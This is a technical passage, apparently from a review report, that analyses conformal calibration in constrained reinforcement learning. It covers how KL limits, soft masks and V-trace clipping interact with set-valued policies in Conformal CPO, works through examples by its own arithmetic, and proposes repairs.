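Changing κ affects whether the question-answering controller reaches the second round, but not what it would observe there. An operator can therefore run all four rounds once for each calibration question, store the answers, and calculate the coverage of any policy at any threshold from the same records. Most decision problems are harder. Changing a robot's policy, for example, changes the states it reaches, so a threshold calibrated under the old policy may fail under the new one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with this by adding an offset to the old threshold, based on how far the scores can shift between the two policies.

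Si and Wei face the same problem in a recommender system, where today's suggestions change what a user wants next. They use the online update and bound the miss rate over the actual sequence of recommendations, so neither the policy nor the critic has to converge. Because nobody knows which items have the highest long-term value, the bound applies to a *proxy target*, a set of items judged good from observable feedback. They also show that good coverage doesn't guarantee good reward. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a set containing both has perfect coverage, but a policy that always picks the second earns nothing. In 19 simulated settings, at least one of their two versions recommended the widest range of items, but the length of user sessions was only competitive.

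*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the policy instead of a set. It starts from a safe policy μ, which has already collected data, and a better but untested policy π. If we estimated the risk of many candidates between the two and chose the one closest to π that looked safe, the selection would bias the chosen estimate downwards, as it does with cost critics. Using prediction sets to select the policy voids their guarantee for the same reason, even if they are valid for any fixed policy.

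Their candidates have the form

π_β(a|s) ∝ min( π(a|s), β · μ(a|s) ).

V-trace with a cap of β evaluates this same policy, but here it is also the policy that runs, so the weights match it. The algorithm raises β in steps and stops before the weighted violation rate, plus an allowance for one worst-case new observation, exceeds the limit.

In the earlier shortcut example, the old policy had a violation rate of 1% and the new one had a rate of 5%. The old policy is the safe one here. With a limit of 2% and a log of 1,000 episodes that matches these rates, β is about 1.7. The resulting policy takes the shortcut in 3.6% of episodes and has a violation rate of 1.8% (own arithmetic).

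Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) · s, where s measures the relative change in β when one calibration observation is replaced. The second term can be large for rare events. The log in the example contains only about ten violations, so losing one of them could change β by around 10%. With s = 0.1, the bound is 11.8%, which is too loose to show that a 2% limit is met (own arithmetic). The theorem also assumes exact weights, but the practical algorithm approximates them because exact weights require too much computation.

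The experiments used looser limits. In an active-learning task, where the program chooses which data to collect next, the method kept violations at the 20% limit. In a simulated search for biological sequences, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% without the method. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials on infeasible proposals.

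## How the KL limit and clipped weights behave with set-based policies

Conformal CPO collects data with the network's policy μ, which uses the action scores as probabilities. It optimises a different policy, S, which chooses uniformly among the actions that score at least κ. The KL limit keeps each new S close to the previous one, but it doesn't keep S close to μ. KL limits and importance ratios work best when probabilities change gradually, but the probabilities under S jump whenever a score crosses κ.

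### Adding and dropping actions

If a set contains n actions, S gives each of them probability 1/n. Cutting a set from m actions to n gives KL(new‖old) = ln(m/n). Adding an action makes this divergence infinite, because the old S gave that action zero probability. The table compares the KL divergence in both directions with the total variation, using values calculated for this report.

| Change to the set | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) | Total variation |
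|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one of three actions | 0.41 | Infinite | 0.33 |
| Drop one of two actions | 0.69 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| Add a third action to two | Infinite | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Swap one of two for another | Infinite | Infinite | 0.50 |

Conformal CPO limits KL(new‖old) to 0.01. If that is an average over observations, as in CPO, an update could drop one of three actions in at most 2.5% of them. A batch of ten questions with at most four rounds each has no more than 40 observations, so dropping one action in a single observation adds at least 0.0101 to the average, which is over the limit. Under a strict limit, an update could not change any set in the batch (own arithmetic).

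Reversing the order of the policies in the KL divergence, as Schulman and colleagues do, would let sets grow but never shrink. This protects coverage, but spending can only rise. The trust-region guarantee holds in either order, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes, but each order rules out a kind of change that the controller needs.

The infinite values come from the KL divergence, not the guarantee, which Achiam and colleagues first prove for the average total variation. A KL limit of 0.01 keeps the average total variation at or below 0.071. An algorithm that limited average total variation to 0.071 directly would have the same worst-case bound, and it could add or drop a third action in 21% of observations (own arithmetic). It would still need a way to search for better sets, because S changes only when a score crosses κ and its gradient is therefore zero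 almost everywhere.

### The soft mask

Si and colleagues avoid both the infinite divergence and the missing gradient with a *soft mask*. Each action gets a weight between 0 and 1,

weight = σ( (μ(a|o) − κ) / h ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and dividing the weights by their sum gives a smoothed version of S. The weight is ½ for a score equal to κ, close to 1 well above it and close to 0 well below it. The width h determines how sharp the transition is. (The paper calls it ε and sets it to 0.01.)

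Suppose the scores are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and κ is 0.05, so the set contains the first two actions. The next table shows the smoothed policy at several widths. The slope is the rate at which the third action's weight rises with its score. The last column is the KL divergence of an update that raises the third score to 0.08 and lowers the first to 0.84, which adds the third action to the set (own arithmetic).

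| Width h | Smoothed policy | Slope | KL(new‖old) of adding the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.29, 0.21) | 2.4 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.6 |
| No smoothing | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0 | Infinite |

With a wide mask, the action enters the set after a single update, but the smoothed policy then chooses an action outside the set 21% of the time, so the algorithm optimises the wrong policy. A narrow mask matches the real set but gives the network almost no signal about what to change. The paper's width of 0.01 is a reasonable compromise. If every observation changed in the same way, the third action would need about seven updates to enter the set. But the network gets a useful signal only for scores near the threshold κ. For an action whose score is 0.1 from κ, the slope is about a five-thousandth of its value at κ (own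 arithmetic).

The width h also has to be small compared with κ. If κ is 0.001 and the network is certain of the first action, the true set contains only that action, but with h = 0.01 the smoothed policy is (0.51, 0.24, 0.24) (own arithmetic). Scores cannot go below zero, so no action can fall far enough below κ for the mask to exclude it. Si and colleagues search for κ in steps of one millionth, which suggests that thresholds this small may occur.

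The soft mask comes from research on classifiers. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021) uses the same sigmoid to train a classifier through the conformal procedure, then returns to hard sets after training so that the coverage guarantee holds. Later work disagrees about how harmful the smoothing is. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025), Jia, Shi and colleagues found that the smoothed set size stayed well above the real one throughout training on a dataset with 100 classes. They avoid smoothing by weighting each training example by the rank of its correct label, and report sets about 21% smaller on average than those of other conformal training methods. The controller has only three actions, so excluded actions can contribute less weight.

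*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) keeps the sigmoid and reports that its method beats three other sigmoid-based methods, especially at small widths. But none of this research has a KL limit, so a classifier can use a narrow mask without the drawback shown in the table's last column.

Even with the soft mask, the KL limit applies to only part of each iteration. The algorithm holds κ fixed while it updates the policy, then changes κ without checking how much S changes. In the example, with a step size of 0.05 and the correct sign, one miss lowers κ from 0.05 to 0.005. The third action immediately enters S, and the KL divergence is 0.50, fifty times δ. The step size shrinks during training, but if it equals t^(−0.6) at update t, a miss at update 1,500 still causes a divergence of about 0.02 (own arithmetic). The threshold κ has to move this freely to restore coverage quickly, so restricting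 its steps to meet the KL limit would weaken the mechanism that maintains coverage.

### What clipping does to a rarely chosen action

With the same scores and the hard threshold, S is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the importance ratios S/μ are 0.56, 6.25 and 0. V-trace with a cap of 1 clips the middle ratio to 1 and therefore evaluates the policy (0.86, 0.14, 0) instead of S, and this policy is much closer to μ than to S.

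Suppose that only the second action gives the right answer, and that the critic is trained on whether the sampled answer is right. It then estimates a success rate of 14%, however much data it is given. S actually succeeds half of the time, and the set always contains the right answer (own arithmetic).

The paper's formula for the coverage critic's signal instead gives each sampled path a 1 if the *whole set* contains a right answer. Clipping then does no harm in this example, because both paths in the set receive the same signal and the critic correctly outputs 100%. But both actions have an advantage of zero, so the critic can't be used to tell which is worth keeping.

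The coverage estimate in the policy update depends on the sampled answer. It multiplies each correct answer by the importance ratio and the size of the set. If only the second action is right, the unclipped estimate is 0.08 × 6.25 × 2 = 100%, which is exact, but clipping reduces it to 0.08 × 1 × 2 = 16%. If only the first action is right, the estimate is 100% with or without clipping, because clipping doesn't affect a ratio below 1.

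Suppose the first action is right on 80% of questions and only the second is right on the other 20%. The set then covers every question, but the clipped estimate of coverage is 83% (own arithmetic). With a target of 90%, the update would act to increase coverage that is already complete. The double counting described earlier raises the estimate, but the two errors do not necessarily cancel.

Clipping also distorts the estimate of how many rounds a policy runs. Suppose the first action is now to accept the guide answer and the second is to ask for another round, with the same scores in every round. The policy that V-trace evaluates runs 1.16 rounds on average and S runs 1.88, while the set-valued controller always runs all four (own arithmetic). The critic therefore underestimates the number of rounds even for S.

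### The authors' reasons

Si and colleagues clip the ratios to keep the critic stable, and describe the resulting bias as negligible. They argue that V-trace is a contraction (an update that always shrinks the largest error) if γc̄ < 1, and that setting both caps to 1 preserves this. Their update has no discount factor, so γ = 1 and γc̄ = 1, which does not meet their stated condition. The critic is stable only because an episode lasts at most four rounds.

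The theorem of Espeholt and colleagues lets ρ̄, the cap that determines which policy the critic evaluates, take any value of at least c̄. A larger ρ̄ adds variance, but this variance doesn't compound over the episode because the ratios capped by ρ̄ are never multiplied together. Conformal CPO sets both caps to the same value, but it could keep c̄ at 1 and raise ρ̄.

The theorem also gives no reason to think the bias is small. Si and colleagues base their claim that it is negligible on the contraction argument, not on a measurement. Espeholt and colleagues expect V-trace to give good estimates for the target policy when the bias is small, for example because ρ̄ is large. In their system, the two policies differ because the learner is a few updates ahead, whereas here S differs from μ by design, however fresh the data are. If the scores were (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) with κ = 0.1, V-trace would evaluate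 (0.505, 0.495, 0), and the bias would be negligible (own arithmetic), but it is not negligible with scores of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02).

For the policy update, they say they clip only the reward gradient, to reduce its variance, and not the cost gradient, because clipping would bias it. This is sensible for a constraint, but it conflicts with their coverage formula, which contains the clipped ratios. Perhaps the code clips the ratios when estimating the level of coverage but not when computing its gradient. The update would then have the right direction for coverage, but the estimate of how far the controller is from its target could be wrong. An unclipped gradient can still be biased by the critic, since the advantage of asking for another round includes the critic's estimate for that round.

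Clipping the reward gradient but not the cost gradient also changes the trade-off between spending and coverage. Suppose another round costs 1 cent more than accepting the guide answer and raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, so each extra right answer costs 5 cents. With the scores above and V-trace's value as the baseline, the clipped reward gradient keeps only 28% of the effect on spending, while the unclipped cost gradient keeps the whole effect on coverage. The update is therefore based on a price of 1.4 cents per extra right answer and favours further rounds too strongly (own arithmetic).

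The paper's last argument is that both the KL limit and V-trace need a stochastic policy. According to the paper, KL is well defined only if the new and old policies can take the same actions. S is stochastic, but its KL(new‖old) still becomes infinite whenever a set grows. The soft mask keeps the divergence finite.

For V-trace, they cite the requirement that the importance ratios average 1 under the behaviour policy. Any target policy meets this requirement if the behaviour policy can take all of its actions, even if the target is deterministic. If S always chose the second action, its ratio would be 1/0.08 = 12.5, and the average would be 0.08 × 12.5 = 1. A set-valued policy breaks the requirement because it takes two actions at once, so the ratios average 2 (own arithmetic). V-trace therefore needs a probability distribution instead of a set, but the distribution can be deterministic.

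### Which guarantees survive

V-trace's original convergence result still holds. For fixed μ, S and κ, a critic that stores its values in a table converges to the value of the policy between μ and S. In training, the critic is a neural network, and its target shifts because μ, S and κ change at every iteration. That target is also still the value of the in-between policy rather than the value of S.

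The proof of CPO's worst-case bound on violations doesn't cover Conformal CPO. It requires states from the policy being updated, that policy's true advantages, and the exact value of its current cost. Conformal CPO uses states from μ, advantages from a clipped critic, and a coverage estimate that can be too high or too low. The proof also omits the later change to κ. Even if the bound held, it would apply to the accuracy of S, not the coverage of the set.

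The product-of-distances bound from off-policy TRPO allows states from another policy, but it is too loose here. In the example, the total variation between μ and S is 0.42. If that is typical of every round and each update keeps the new S within 0.071 of the old one in total variation, the bound for four rounds is about 0.71 times the largest advantage (own arithmetic). That advantage can be close to 1 when the value is a probability. The adaptive trust region from off-policy TRC would shrink the step. With the hard S, it would allow no step, since μ sometimes takes the third action and S never does. With the smoothed S and δ = 0.01, it would allow a KL divergence of about 0.00025, a fortieth of the usual limit (own arithmetic).

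The coverage guarantees don't depend on the KL limit, clipping or smoothing, whether they come from the final calibration or from the online rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues with its sign corrected. Errors from clipping and smoothing therefore lead to larger sets or higher spending instead of missed coverage. No theorem shows that Conformal CPO finds the controller with the lowest spending, or even one with lower spending than calibrated CPO. The evidence for its lower spending comes from the experiments.

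### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to raise the cap. The threshold already limits the ratios, because every action in the set scores at least κ. With κ = 0.05, no ratio can exceed 10. The table shows the example in which only the second action is right, with the standard error of the coverage estimate for a batch of ten such questions (own arithmetic).

| Cap | Policy that V-trace evaluates | Success rate of that policy | Average coverage estimate | Standard error |
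|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.86, 0.14, 0) | 14% | 16% | 17 points |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.24, 0) | 24% | 32% | 34 points |
| 4 | (0.61, 0.39, 0) | 39% | 64% | 69 points |
| 6.25 or more | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 50% | 100% | 107 points |

Removing the bias makes the estimate for a single batch almost useless. In 43% of batches, μ never chooses the second action, so the estimate is zero whatever the cap. Larger caps would need much larger batches, or a critic that averages over many batches.

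The algorithm would not need the ratios if it collected fresh episodes with the smoothed S, which still tries excluded actions occasionally. CPO's bound would then apply to that policy, provided κ stayed fixed and the estimates were exact. In the spending example, the smoothed S runs about 1.8 rounds per question and μ runs 1.1, so collecting the data would take about two-thirds more rounds (own arithmetic).

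Mixing old and fresh data is less demanding, and Schmitt and colleagues derive how much fresh data the mixture needs. In their analysis, clipping is a problem only if it changes which action looks best. Suppose the first action is right 30% of the time and the second 60%. Clipping reduces the second action's apparent value to 9.6%, so the first looks better. If both policies visit the state equally often, I calculate that at least 40% of the data must come from S for the second action to look better again. That is far more than the one-eighth that was enough in Schmitt and colleagues' tests.

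The algorithm could also use fresh data for the constraint only. Conformal CPO already checks whether the updated controller's sets contain the right answers in order to adjust κ. The next policy update could use those checks to estimate current coverage, much as off-policy TRC uses the newest episodes to estimate current cost. This would remove the clipping and double counting from the estimate of current coverage, but not from the predicted effect of the update. Ten questions give a standard error of 9 percentage points at 90% coverage (own arithmetic), so the algorithm would have to average over many iterations while the policy keeps changing.

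For this controller, exact enumeration looks better than any of these. If an operator runs all four rounds once for each training question, as suggested earlier for calibration, the algorithm can sum over the few possible paths to find the exact accuracy of S on the stored answers, and the true coverage and spending of the set-valued controller. It needs no importance ratios or V-trace critic, but it still needs a soft mask or another way to search over sets.

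For HotpotQA, this takes 4,000 rounds for 1,000 training questions. Training with new episodes takes at least 15,000 rounds, unless the operator already reuses stored answers (own arithmetic). The later rounds on MMLU involve random sampling, so one stored run captures only one possible set of answers. Storing several runs per question would reduce the risk of fitting the policy to random variation in the answers. Enumeration is also impractical when the number of paths grows quickly with episode length.
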